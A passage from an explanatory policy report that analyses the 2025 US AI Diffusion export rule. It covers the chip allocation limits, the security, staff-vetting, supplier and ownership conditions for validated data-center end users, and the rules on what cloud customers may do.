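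Another complaint was that the limits would tighten as chips improved. CSIS calculates that the country allocation of 50,000 H100s equaled about 22,000 B200s, or 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s. The computing power is the same in each case, so the conversion alone does not show that a country would have lost anything. The problem was instead that the country allocation stayed fixed for three years while leading developers were building much larger clusters. The National ceiling, though, rose eightfold over the same period.

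European Union officials also criticized the rule. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the list, so the rule treated companies within a single market differently. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, argued that the United States and the EU were close security and economic allies whose companies depended on the transatlantic market. Gulf states in the middle group had less reason to complain because their buyers had needed licenses since 2023, and CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the clearer terms. Malaysia, which had faced far fewer restrictions, stood to lose the most.

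The White House replied that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify for the exception, and that the country allocation left room for governments, healthcare providers and other local businesses. BIS added that the rule placed no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so a country did not need its own large cluster to benefit from them. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, defended the location limits as a way to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models within the United States and closely allied countries.

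For the industry as a whole, that last aim would mostly have meant keeping the existing distribution of AI data center capacity. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the United States already had more than half of the world's capacity, and that it and the listed partners together had more than three-quarters. The 50 and 25 percent limits mattered more to individual companies with unusual plans, such as Oracle, and to countries whose capacity was growing quickly from a small base.

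Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule, calling it essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling. Anthropic develops AI models and does not sell chips, so limits on foreign chip sales would have cost it much less than they would have cost Nvidia.

Both sides of the debate over the limits could cite Malaysia. CSIS reports that the country's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, which shows how much business the limits put at risk. But CSIS also expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of that capacity by 2027. A cap on chips would have slowed this growth whether or not the tenants were Chinese, whereas conditions on VEU status could address the tenants directly.

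## Cybersecurity and physical security requirements

BIS put the security conditions for data-center VEU status in a new supplement to the export regulations, Supplement No. 10 to part 748. Most of the technical standards it used already existed. For cybersecurity, it chose the strictest standard that US agencies apply to cloud services holding unclassified data. For the building, it cited a Defense Department manual on rooms for highly sensitive intelligence. An accredited assessor would have checked compliance with the main cybersecurity standard every year. For most other requirements, BIS relied on operators to certify their own compliance and keep records that officials could audit.

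Borrowing existing standards gave companies an established target and saved BIS a great deal of drafting. It also created difficulties abroad, because some of the standards depend on a US agency, a US security clearance or a government official, none of which a private data center in Malaysia would have.

### The clauses, the proof and the deadlines

The table follows the paragraph numbers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines. All of these paragraphs applied to both Universal and National VEUs.

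| Paragraph | What the operator had to do | Outside standard | Specific proof | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Keep the weights of the most advanced closed models at permitted sites | None | None | From approval; site security by January 15, 2026 |
| 10 | Account for chips, facility by facility | None | Reports on February 1 and August 1 | From approval |
| 11 | Monitor its own compliance | None | Five years of records; notice of any unmet requirement | From approval |
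| 14, opening and (a)–(b) | Protect systems and data | NIST 800-53, FedRAMP High and nine named controls | Yearly attestation by an accredited assessor | January 15, 2026 |
| 14(c)–(e) | Guard against seizure and tampering; plan security in layers | None | None | January 15, 2026 |
| 14(f) | Secure the building | Three sections of a Defense Department manual | None | January 15, 2026 |
| 15 | Log usage; restrict access to model weights | Guidance from two US security agencies | Usage logs | January 15, 2026 |
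| 16 | Protect chips in transit | None | Report of theft, loss or tampering within 30 days | From approval |
| 17 | Dispose of chips safely | None | "Verifiable" procedures | From approval |

BIS postponed only paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 (the last covers staff vetting), so the other duties would apparently have applied as soon as a company began using its status. No operator had to meet the January 2026 deadline because BIS had stopped enforcing the framework by then.

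BIS required a yearly attestation only for "the above NIST 800-53 requirements", which left out the building manual, the transport plan and the AI-specific measures in paragraph 15. An operator could have received a clean attestation while breaching paragraph 15 by keeping a customer's model weights on a device shared with another company. BIS could have discovered this in an audit, but it did not commit to an audit schedule.

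### What FedRAMP High is

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for US government agencies. It takes its requirements from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls that FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition* describes as covering federal information systems and organizations. A control is a single safeguard, such as locking an account after several failed logins. NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organization to fill in, such as who must receive a policy. FedRAMP fills in many of these itself and lists its values in a separate column of its *NIST 800-53 Security Controls Catalog Revision 5*.

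FedRAMP groups the controls into baselines according to how much harm a breach would do. Its *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 156 controls in the Low baseline, 323 in Moderate and 410 in High. According to Schellman, a security assessment firm, an operator chooses High when a breach would be catastrophic for the operator and its customers, including federal agencies.

BIS placed advanced model weights and proprietary techniques for training advanced models in the highest category for confidentiality, integrity and availability. High confidentiality makes sense for weights that a foreign intelligence service might want to copy. The case for high availability is weaker, since a day-long outage in a data center's model service would not send chips or weights to China.

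To the 410 controls BIS added a list of nine, which it identified only by their codes:

- AC-3(7): access according to a person's role;
- AT-2(1): practical exercises in security training;
- CA-8(3): test break-ins at the facility;
- CM-7(4): a list of forbidden software;
- CM-11(2): software installation only by users with special privileges;
- IR-4(14): a security operations center;
- PE-3(3): guards at entrances around the clock;
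- PM-3: budgeting for security;
- PS-7: security rules for contractors' staff.

Two of the nine listed controls add little or nothing to the High baseline. PS-7 is already in the baseline, and CM-7(4) is weaker than an existing baseline control that blocks all software except an approved list. The test break-ins and permanent guards are more substantial because they apply to the building as well as the network.

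BIS did not name an edition of either standard. It evidently meant the fifth revision of the NIST catalog, because some of the nine controls first appeared there. NIST issued an update in August 2025, and FedRAMP planned to include it in the baselines without asking for public comment. FedRAMP then launched consolidated rules on June 24, 2026, according to its *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), and now organizes its certification rules by class. If BIS had enforced its rule through 2026, it would have had to explain which version of FedRAMP High it meant.

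### Who would assess a site with no US government customers

A cloud company normally seeks FedRAMP authorization so that it can sell to US agencies, and an agency decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A data center in Malaysia that serves only private companies has no agency to make that decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore required security "consistent with" FedRAMP High instead of a FedRAMP authorization. Its public summary was less precise, referring only to "compliance with FedRAMP High for chips and data security".

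The operator would have hired a Third-Party Assessment Organization, a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes. BIS accepted only firms that had already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The firm would have examined the Malaysian site and attested each year that the site met the requirements. The operator would have made the attestation available to BIS.

The main difference from ordinary FedRAMP is that no government customer would have reviewed the assessor's findings before relying on them. BIS could have reviewed them itself, but it did not say it would, and an export control agency may not have the specialists needed to review hundreds of controls. BIS called for compliance certified "as appropriate" for its conditions, but it did not explain who would decide how the standard should apply abroad. If a control referred to a US agency, the assessor would presumably have had to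 find a sensible equivalent.

### Logging, incident reporting and encryption

Access logging is a control that might protect both chips and data. Under FedRAMP High, an operator records events such as logins, file access and changes to privileges, with the time, source, outcome and user identity for each. Someone reading the logs should be able to see that an administrator copied a customer's model weights, provided the administrator could not erase the logs. In paragraph 15, BIS added logs of how customers used the service, including outside programming interfaces and tools for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). For example, the security log might record that a customer logged in, while the usage log might record that the customer then fine-tuned a model for six hours.

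Incident reporting is harder to transfer to a foreign site. FedRAMP providers report security incidents to US government bodies and affected agency customers within set times. An operator with no agency customers would have to work out whom to tell. BIS is the most natural recipient, but it set no deadline for reporting a network intrusion. It required notice whenever any requirement was unmet, without saying how soon, and its 30-day limit appeared only in the paragraph on transport. Applicants also had to describe their plans for handling incidents, and CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, still showed this question in June 2026. BIS could have used the answers to agree on a reporting deadline with each applicant.

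The High baseline calls for sensitive data to be encrypted in storage and over networks, using cryptographic software or hardware that the US government has validated. Someone who stole a storage drive could not read its data without the key. But a model usually cannot run while its weights are encrypted, so the operator's machines first decrypt them into memory, where someone who takes over the running server may be able to copy them. BIS therefore needed other measures to protect weights in use.

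### What the rule required for stored weights

BIS limited where a VEU could store the weights of advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights). The VEU could store them in the United States or the 18 listed partner countries. Elsewhere, apart from Macau and Country Group D:5, it could use a facility only if a company headquartered in one of these countries owned or operated it and the site met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. For example, a company from the United Arab Emirates could not have stored such weights in an Abu Dhabi building that it both owned and operated, but it could have done so if an American company operated the building and the site met those paragraphs.

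BIS applied the same three paragraphs beyond the VEU program. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, the license exception for listed countries let companies based there receive controlled weights at sites elsewhere only if those sites complied with the paragraphs, whether or not they had VEU status. BIS exempted intentional publication, so a developer could still release its weights to everyone.

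Paragraph 15 also limited how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. The operator had to determine the output rate the interface needed for its legitimate purpose, monitor the flow and block anything faster. If the permitted rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, closely reviewed programming interface, such as one for sending questions to the model and receiving answers.

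Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, so that its weights fill one terabyte. Six months contain about 15.8 million seconds. The threshold is therefore

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

This is roughly 16,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) a second. A service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 1,000 users produces about 200,000 bytes a second, enough to send out the whole file in about two months. The operator would have to restrict it to a narrow interface. An ordinary file transfer could move the same terabyte in a few hours, so the limit would give the operator much more time to notice a theft. The limit would not help if the thief found a connection the operator had not identified.

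BIS also required the operator to store controlled weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator had to follow every best practice in "Deploying AI Systems Securely", an information sheet from the National Security Agency (NSA), and related actions recommended by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies wrote this guidance as advice. Making all of it mandatory is awkward because good advice often leaves room for judgment, and a company certifying compliance needs to know exactly what it is promising.

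### The building and its entrances

For the building, BIS cited three sections of DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023). A SCIF is a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a room or building where officials handle intelligence that requires special access controls. DoD notes that even ordinary Top Secret information does not require one. BIS did not demand that data centers become SCIFs, but it took these rules from that setting:

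- Perimeter walls. The cited section contains no complete wall specification. DoD explains there that builders may vary the wall designs suggested in a separate intelligence-community document, as long as the walls meet its security standards.
- Emergency exits. The doors need an approved deadbolt, an alarm that is always on and no handle or other hardware on the outside.
- Intrusion detection. The operator installs sensors on perimeter doors and openings such as roof hatches, and motion sensors along the routes to whatever it is protecting. The system needs encrypted alarm lines and 24 hours of standby power.

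The exit door requirements seem sensible and easy to copy, but the wall requirements are more confusing. DoD designs the walls partly to stop people outside from overhearing conversations, which is a minor concern in a hall full of loud cooling fans. It also expects a site security manager to choose the wall type with an accrediting official's approval. A private data center abroad has no such official, and BIS did not name a substitute.

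The alarm section would have caused more trouble. DoD requires installations to comply with UL 2050, which is available only to organizations involved in US national industrial security work, so many foreign operators could not have read the standard they were supposed to meet. DoD also allows only cleared personnel inside the protected area to change the alarm settings. BIS could have accepted local equivalents for both requirements, but it did not mention any.

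When BIS drew on the manual, it left out DoD's ban on cameras inside the perimeter, which would have removed one of the main security tools in most data centers. BIS was stricter about windows. It banned them from the server core altogether, while DoD tries to minimize them but allows sealed ones that nobody can see through. The ban would have required few changes, since server halls rarely have windows.

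Each data center also needed either guards patrolling at all hours or a perimeter detection system and a response within 15 minutes. An operator that chose the detection system would still have needed guards at its entrances, because PE-3(3), on the list of extra controls, required them. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so thieves with 15 minutes might remove a few servers but not a large part of a cluster. But they could carry out a drive containing a model's weights in far less time.

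Two other requirements had no outside standard. The operator needed software and hardware to "detect and defeat" tampering, and procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. The seizure requirement seems aimed at host governments as well as criminals. A company can store its chips securely and plan how to disable them, but it cannot lawfully turn away police who have a court order. An agreement between the US and host governments would probably reduce that risk more than anything in the operator's security plan.

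### One server from delivery to retirement

If a Malaysian data-center operator with National VEU status orders an eight-chip server from a supplier in Taiwan, the operator and supplier first agree on a shipment security plan. The plan includes vetted carriers, measures against theft and tampering, and a record of everyone who has custody of the server. BIS made the operator responsible for the chips in transit, even if the supplier hired the carrier.

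The operator should first notice a missing chip at delivery, when it inspects the shipment and compares it with the supplier's written notice. If any chips are missing, the operator must tell BIS within 30 days, which is long enough for stolen chips to reach another country.

The server next appears in the operator's half-yearly inventory and in the separate chip account due about two weeks later. BIS can compare these with the supplier's report of how many items it sent. A mismatch would reveal a chip that disappeared in transit without the operator reporting it. The check is useful because a dishonest operator cannot pass it without the supplier's help.

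Suppose someone removes two chips on August 2, the day after a chip account is due. The operator's monitoring software would normally detect the loss within minutes, and FedRAMP High also calls for an up-to-date inventory of equipment. The operator would then have to notify BIS if the loss left a security requirement unmet. But the next routine report is not due until January 15, about five and a half months later, and a dishonest operator could keep listing the chips. BIS would then depend on an on-site audit, a tip or the discovery of the chips elsewhere to learn of the loss.

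A drafting problem made the chip accounting less reliable. BIS called for a "complete facility-specific chip accounting", but the clause on quantities and types excludes facilities in "countries not listed" among the close partners. Read literally, the clause omits Malaysia and every other middle-group country, where BIS had most reason to count chips. This was probably a mistake, since the next clause covers total computing power everywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5, but BIS would still have needed to correct it before relying on the reports.

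An easier way to hide a theft is to report the stolen chips as failures. If 2 percent of a company's 100,000 chips failed each year, 100 stolen chips would be hard to spot among the 2,000 reported failures. Failed chips also stop counting toward the company's chip limit, so it could order replacements for the stolen ones.

When an operator retires chips, it needs a verifiable procedure for clearing and disposing of them. It could, for example, record each serial number and obtain a certificate of destruction, though BIS did not prescribe a method. BIS did require that old chips not help anyone exceed a chip limit or carry out a prohibited activity. Erasing the data would not be enough to meet that requirement, because an erased chip is just as useful to a smuggler. The operator needs separate authorization to sell a server to another company, and BIS should find the sale recorded in the next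 chip account.

### Cost and feasibility

There is little direct evidence of what these requirements cost. No data center appears to have received public approval, so no operator is known to have built or refitted a site to meet them. BIS received 67 public comments on the diffusion framework, according to the Federal Register (2025), but industry's best-known objections concerned chip limits, foreign competition and general complexity. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* mentions that many US technology companies warned the rule would disrupt and harm American business. Those warnings are too general to show that 410 controls or a roving guard would be unaffordable.

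Site size probably matters most, because many of the costs are fixed. Suppose that meeting the requirements costs $20 million (an invented figure) and that an H100 costs $30,000. Compliance would then add less than 1 percent to the $3 billion chip bill for a data center with 100,000 chips, but about 13 percent to the $150 million bill for one with 5,000. Smaller buyers could often do without VEU status, so the companies that needed it were generally planning the largest sites and could best afford the expense.

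Large cloud providers would also have had an advantage. Microsoft, Amazon and Google already had services with FedRAMP High authorization, and therefore staff who knew the controls and had worked with qualified assessors. A new operator in the Gulf would have had to learn the system from the beginning. But the large providers also had many more buildings. BIS wrote that "the VEU's datacenters" had to comply and did not clearly limit this to sites that received chips under the authorization. A broad reading could have required a company to refit older data centers around the world, which would have been much more expensive than designing one new site to comply.

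BIS responded to the practical difficulties mainly by giving companies more time to comply. It cited the legal requirement that its rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and explained that a delay would let companies study the framework and comment before they had to comply. But even with the later deadline for the main security paragraphs, a foreign company would not have gained access to a restricted alarm standard.

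BIS also recognized that one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may provide the guards. An applicant that could not certify everything itself could name the other companies and obtain written assurances from them. In principle, this made the rules workable for rented space, but a landlord with many tenants might not agree to rebuild its walls for one of them.

More broadly, the White House defended the burden of these requirements by arguing that the United States should not "offshore" critical AI technology, and should work with companies and foreign governments on security standards as they built their AI industries. BIS also cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out powerful cyberattacks.

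If the danger was that serious, one could also object that the requirements were too weak. Foreign intelligence services would be among the most likely thieves of such a model, but FedRAMP High is a standard for unclassified data. The output limits and dedicated storage in paragraph 15 addressed this threat more directly, but BIS did not require the outside assessor to check them.

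## Vetting of staff, suppliers and ties to embargoed countries

A data center's staff, suppliers and owners may all have legitimate ways past its locks and firewalls. BIS's January 2025 guidelines covered staff in paragraph 18, suppliers and investments in paragraph 3, ownership in paragraph 13, and military and intelligence ties in paragraph 2. An applicant had to remove certain Chinese equipment and end military ties, but it could keep many commercial relationships with Chinese companies if it reported them. It had to screen staff of any nationality mainly by their past employers.

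BIS did not give separate reasons for each paragraph. In the preamble, it cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It also thought some risk of theft or diversion remained even when the operator had US approval and the country was a US ally.

### Who had to be screened

Operators had to do the screening themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for more checks as a person's access increased:

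- **The workforce at large.** Paragraph 18 required no checks on employees without access to the data center or its systems, such as sales staff in another building.
- **People with access to the building or its systems.** The operator needed a plan for vetting all of them, including contractors, but could choose the checks.
- **People allowed into the data center without an escort.** The operator had to apply tests that BIS specified.

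The operator was to check people first against US sanctions lists, chiefly the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), whose assets Americans must freeze, and then to check their work history. It was to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service based in Macau or Country Group D:5, or for a party on the Entity List or a US sanctions list. Someone who had worked for any other company headquartered in those places could still qualify after further checks for continuing ties that might lead them to act for such a company.

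BIS set no time limit on work history and did not distinguish between types of government job. Country Group D:5 includes Iraq, Lebanon and Sudan as well as China, so a former teacher at a state school in Beirut would have failed the test, as would a former Chinese intelligence officer. BIS wrote that such people "should" be excluded, though it used "must" in most of the paragraph. An operator might have argued that "should" left room for exceptions, but acting on that reading would have risked its validated end-user status.

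The tests also had a gap, because they applied to people with "unescorted access to the VEU data center," which most naturally means physical access. On that reading, an administrator in another city who had full control of the servers needed only whatever checks the operator's own plan included. This makes little sense for model weights, since a remote administrator may be able to copy them, while a technician who replaces fans can touch the chips but may have no password. BIS set no special test for people with access to weights. A careful operator would have applied the specified tests to both groups, and BIS could have required this for a National VEU, since it could add requirements for risky locations.

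### Repeat checks and insider threats

Paragraph 11 required ongoing monitoring of all the vetting requirements, so a single check at hiring would not have been enough, but paragraph 18 did not specify how often to repeat the checks. FedRAMP High also calls for rescreening, but its intervals refer to US security clearances and other US government job categories. Each foreign operator would therefore have had to choose its own schedule. Operators could check names against sanctions lists every day, but investigating someone's continuing ties that often would be impractical.

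BIS also required a program to detect, assess, disclose and manage insider threats, in accordance with a CISA guide. The program had to give particular attention to insiders who could give others access or enable prohibited uses. For example, an operator might look for an administrator who copies large files at night, or a technician who keeps entering a hall where no work is scheduled.

This program might have done more for security than the work-history test. A private company in Malaysia can search public sanctions lists but not US intelligence files, and it may be unable to confirm what someone did in China ten years ago. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit an employee with no suspicious history.

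Paragraph 18 contained no separate training requirement, though FedRAMP High already required security training that covers insider threats. BIS also did not require staff to report foreign contacts or travel, which the US government requires of people with security clearances. An operator could have required such reporting in its own program.

### Employment law, privacy and discrimination

The staff rules could have caused legal trouble in some countries. EU data protection law requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting information about their staff. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or national law, so a condition in a US export regulation would not be enough. The employer would probably have to show instead that its legitimate interests outweighed the employee's privacy, which is easier to do for a search of a public sanctions list than for questions about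 someone's relatives or debts in China.

The discrimination problem is less direct, because the work-history test applied to every nationality. It would have cleared a Chinese citizen who had worked only for European companies and excluded a British engineer who had worked for Huawei. BIS also relaxed a US export rule that does depend on nationality, under which giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export to that employee's country. In the preamble, BIS waived the resulting license requirement for controlled model weights if the employer was headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 listed partners.

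Even so, Chinese citizens are much more likely than others to have worked for a Chinese company or government body, so the test would have excluded them more often. Many countries treat such an effect as indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. Employers may also simply reject Chinese applicants instead of investigating each one's career. In 2023 General Motors paid a penalty to settle US Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against workers who were not US citizens.

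BIS made no exception for countries where local law forbade a check, though it had made one for customer lists. In those countries, an operator's main option would have been to escort any employee it could not lawfully screen. Escorting might work for an occasional visitor but is impractical for a technician who works every night shift.

### Suppliers and equipment

In paragraph 3, the Bureau of Industry and Security required an applicant to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on three categories of products:

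- AI chips above the main control threshold, and servers containing them, from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country;
- advanced networking equipment from such companies, which BIS defined by control-list codes for telecommunications, encryption and fast links between computers;
- equipment and services that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lists as national security risks, including Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment and some Chinese surveillance cameras.

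The applicant also had to obey Commerce Department decisions about risky information technology, even if it did no business in the United States. In 2024, for instance, the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. A Saudi operator would apparently have had to stop using that software.

The case for restricting network equipment is fairly strong, because a manufacturer often supplies software updates and repairs for years after the sale and could use them to open a hidden route into the network. The restriction on Chinese AI chips is harder to justify on those grounds, since a Huawei server in a separate hall poses little danger to Nvidia servers elsewhere. But that restriction would have helped American chipmakers keep large customers, and BIS described US technological leadership as a national security aim of the framework.

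For chips and networking equipment, the test was where the manufacturer was headquartered. A data center could keep a network switch that an American company had made in China, but not one that Huawei had made in Europe. The application questions, as reproduced in BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, instead asked for a plan to "limit" the Chinese-origin equipment specified in paragraph 3. That wording is weaker than "eliminate", and it refers to the product's origin rather than its maker's headquarters. An applicant would have been wise to meet both versions.

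Paragraph 3 did not divide the data center into zones, so its restrictions applied to both the management network and the AI cluster. They may also have covered the company's offices. The application questions referred to the "data-center environment and supply chain", which supports a narrower reading, but the guidelines did not include that limit.

BIS did not define dependence either. It gave no percentage, number of supplier tiers to investigate or method of proof. A single Chinese switch that an operator could quickly remove might not be a dependency in the ordinary sense, but relying on this argument would have been risky. Components are a harder case, because Chinese companies make many of the optical modules that connect AI servers. It is unclear from the text whether an American switch that uses them would have been acceptable. Ordinary transformers, batteries and cooling equipment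 were outside the three categories, so a data center could still have run on Chinese power equipment.

The January 2026 deadline did not cover the supplier rules, so an applicant had to replace its network before approval, without knowing whether it would receive any chips.

### Ownership, investment and military ties

An applicant had to end some relationships and only report others:

| Relationship | What the applicant had to do | Paragraph |
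|---|---|---|
| Research agreement or joint activity with a military or military-intelligence end user | End it | 2 |
| Investment in certain Chinese technology companies | Follow US outbound investment rules | 3 |
| Joint venture with a company from Macau or a D:5 country, or with a party on the Entity List or SDN list | Report it | 3 |
| Shareholder or lender from any of these groups | Report the stake or debt | 3 |
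| Control or influence connected with Macau or a D:5 country | Ensure that there is none | 13 |

**Military ties.** The reason for this rule is that a company doing research with the Chinese military might share computing power or expertise with it. But BIS did not name any countries in paragraph 2, and it borrowed a definition of "military end user" that covers national armed services and police generally. Read literally, the paragraph would have disqualified Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud services to the US military. BIS presumably meant the armed forces of D:5 countries and Macau, because the application questions covered military relationships there. In the preamble, BIS gave direct sales and contracts as examples of relationships to disclose.

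The rule also covered parent companies, subsidiaries and staff acting in a professional capacity. An engineer's joint project with a Chinese military laboratory would have counted if it was part of the job, but a friendship with someone who worked there would not have.

**Outbound investment.** US Treasury rules bar Americans from some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies and require them to report others. BIS applied these rules to VEUs of any nationality, but withheld one of the exceptions available to American investors. It also covered their parent companies, so a sovereign wealth fund that owned a Gulf cloud operator would have had to follow the rules across its entire portfolio. A fund with large holdings in Chinese technology might reasonably have decided to forgo the chips.

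BIS exempted stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, from reporting, but only in companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or a listed partner country. A company whose shares traded mainly in Abu Dhabi had to report any Chinese shareholding, however small.

For any exempt company worth more than $100 million, the $1 million limit was the lower one. In a company worth $1 trillion, $1 million is 0.0001 percent of the shares. Large companies often cannot identify such small investors, who may hold shares through brokers and funds. BIS also required companies to add together the holdings of affiliated investors and of Chinese government bodies. This would have revealed a large position split among several state agencies, but only if the company could identify every agency.

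BIS took the test in paragraph 13 from US defense contracting, where it is called foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a US company can fall under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs. BIS adapted the test to foreign companies by considering only influence from Macau and D:5 countries, so Saudi government ownership of a Saudi operator was not itself a problem.

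Wiley's *New DOD Rules on Contractor Reporting and Mitigating Foreign Ownership* lists factors such as the identity of the foreign interest and its government, the company's compliance with US law and the sensitivity of the information. BIS listed several "additional" factors, although the U.S. Army's *FOCI Factors* already includes two of them, past unauthorized technology transfers and international security agreements. Others included the company's finances and any counterintelligence concerns about senior managers and owners. Nationality could matter here because BIS mentioned these people's connections with nationals of D:5 countries as well as with governments and companies.

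A defense contractor can often keep a foreign investor if it accepts measures to limit the investor's influence, which Wiley notes the reviewing agency may recommend. Paragraph 13 mentions no such measures and calls for "no" FOCI factors related to the countries of concern. That is a strict standard for a commercial company with no classified work, although the Defense Department has since moved in a similar direction. *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a May 2026 proposal to extend FOCI review to contractors and lower-tier subcontractors without classified work.

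### A Gulf cloud operator

Suppose a private cloud company in Abu Dhabi wants National VEU status for a new AI data center. The company uses Huawei switches, a Chinese technology fund owns 8 percent of it, and its 400 employees come from 30 countries. It also hosts some computer systems for the UAE's armed forces.

The company has to remove the Huawei switches from the data center because they are on the FCC's list, regardless of how advanced they are. G42 made a similar replacement. The company should also check its security cameras. If the head office uses Huawei equipment on a separate network, the text is unclear on whether the company can keep it, so the company would have to ask BIS or replace the equipment as a precaution.

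The company must report the Chinese fund's 8 percent stake, but paragraph 3 does not require the fund to sell. The outcome depends on paragraph 13, which gives no permitted percentage. The standard form for US defense contractors includes a question about foreign holdings of 5 percent or more, so the fund's stake would at least attract questions. The fund has a reasonable case for keeping its stake if it is passive and has no board seat, but a poor one if it can veto budgets or appoint a director.

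Most of the staff need no screening under paragraph 18, because they never enter the data center or use its systems. For people who need unescorted access, the tests produce results like these:

| Person | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen who has worked only for European companies | Passes the work-history test |
| British engineer who once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List | Excluded |
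| Lebanese technician who once worked for a ministry in Beirut | Excluded |
| Indian technician who worked for a private Chinese software company on no US list | Further checks |
| Pakistani guard from an outside security firm, with no relevant work history | Passes the work-history test |

The company does not have to dismiss the British engineer or the Lebanese technician. It can move them to other work or escort them in the data center. But if it makes the engineer a remote administrator, someone BIS wanted to exclude may have more access to customers' data than before.

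The review committee would have to decide how to treat the company's work for the UAE's armed forces, which the literal wording of paragraph 2 forbids, and how much influence the Chinese fund has. Because approval had to be unanimous, one skeptical department could block the application over the fund's 8 percent stake, which the rules did not expressly prohibit. The company's other shareholders would therefore have a strong incentive to buy out the fund before the company applied.

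## Limits on whom a data center could serve and what customers could train

Cloud customers can use a data center remotely, so checks on staff and visitors do not cover them. In January 2025 BIS regulated these customers mostly by what they did with the chips. A data center with VEU status could rent computing power to an ordinary Chinese company that wanted to run an existing AI model, but it could not let the Chinese military use the chips at all. It needed BIS's permission to train one of the largest models for a company based outside the United States and its 18 listed partners.

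### How export law treated rented chips

When a company in Shenzhen rents a server in Malaysia, only its data and results cross a border. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) placed such rentals outside the EAR because the provider was performing a service and was not sending the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality and did not become the exporter of whatever the customer produced. Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out in *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the user. An engineering firm that kept controlled designs on a rented server, for example, would have to get its own license before sending them abroad.

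In 2014 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the same reasoning covered software that customers used online without downloading it, and BIS confirmed that it did. DeButts (2014) counted this as BIS's third opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the explanation of how providers could serve customers abroad without needing export authorization.

Providers still had some obligations. Under the 2009 opinion, a provider that sent controlled software or non-public technical instructions to a customer was exporting them. An American also needed a license for any service that he or she knew would directly assist missile work in a Country Group D:4 country, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS counted awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Treasury Department sanctions could also forbid the service itself. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds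 Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a user in Iran, where the cloud provider may not be exporting software in BIS's view but is exporting a service in violation of Treasury rules.

In the 2009 opinion, BIS also said that if a license or license exception restricted who could use an exported computer, the restriction still applied when the owner used the computer to provide a cloud service. One license exception at the time, for example, let companies export certain computers on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. This principle was more useful for the later data-center program because BIS could control who rented a chip by attaching conditions when it approved the chip's delivery, without treating the rental as an export.

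### The customer clauses

In October 2024, BIS published sample conditions in the Federal Register. One would have denied access to "any national" working for a party on the Entity List, whatever their citizenship. Another referred to entities of concern, but BIS did not define the term or say whether a Chinese company's subsidiary would be one.

The January 2025 rule contained outright bans, activities that needed permission, and duties to check or ask questions:

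| Provision | Legal effect | What it covered | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 9 | Ban | Use of the chips for certain military, intelligence and abusive purposes | End use and type of organization |
| Paragraph 4 | BIS permission needed | Handing over chips or servers | Location, headquarters, employer, list membership or diversion risk |
| Paragraph 7 | BIS permission needed | Training the largest closed models | Customer's headquarters and location of the training |
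| ECCN 4E091 | License needed | Sending the weights of those models to someone | Recipient's location, headquarters and ultimate parent |
| Paragraph 11 | Duty to check | Compliance with all the VEU conditions | The test in each condition |
| Red flag 28 | Duty to inquire | Helping certain customers train those models | Customer's headquarters and ultimate parent |

Paragraph 9 was the strictest of these. It made the operator "responsible for ensuring" that nobody used the chips to support military or intelligence bodies located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS could add similar bodies from other countries by informing the operator. The paragraph also covered the sensitive end uses in part 744 of the EAR, along with censorship, unlawful surveillance and other activities that enable human rights abuses. Because it governed how the chips were used, it covered remote customers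 as well as people who took possession of a chip. An operator could apparently breach it even after careful checks, because reasonable efforts to prevent these uses were not enough.

Paragraph 4 restricts only the transfer of chips, assemblies and computers. Although it names many restricted parties, it does not limit cloud customers, because a customer who rents a server remotely does not receive it. The restricted parties include anyone working for a party on the Entity List, the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions lists or the Treasury's SDN list, as well as employees of D:5 governments.

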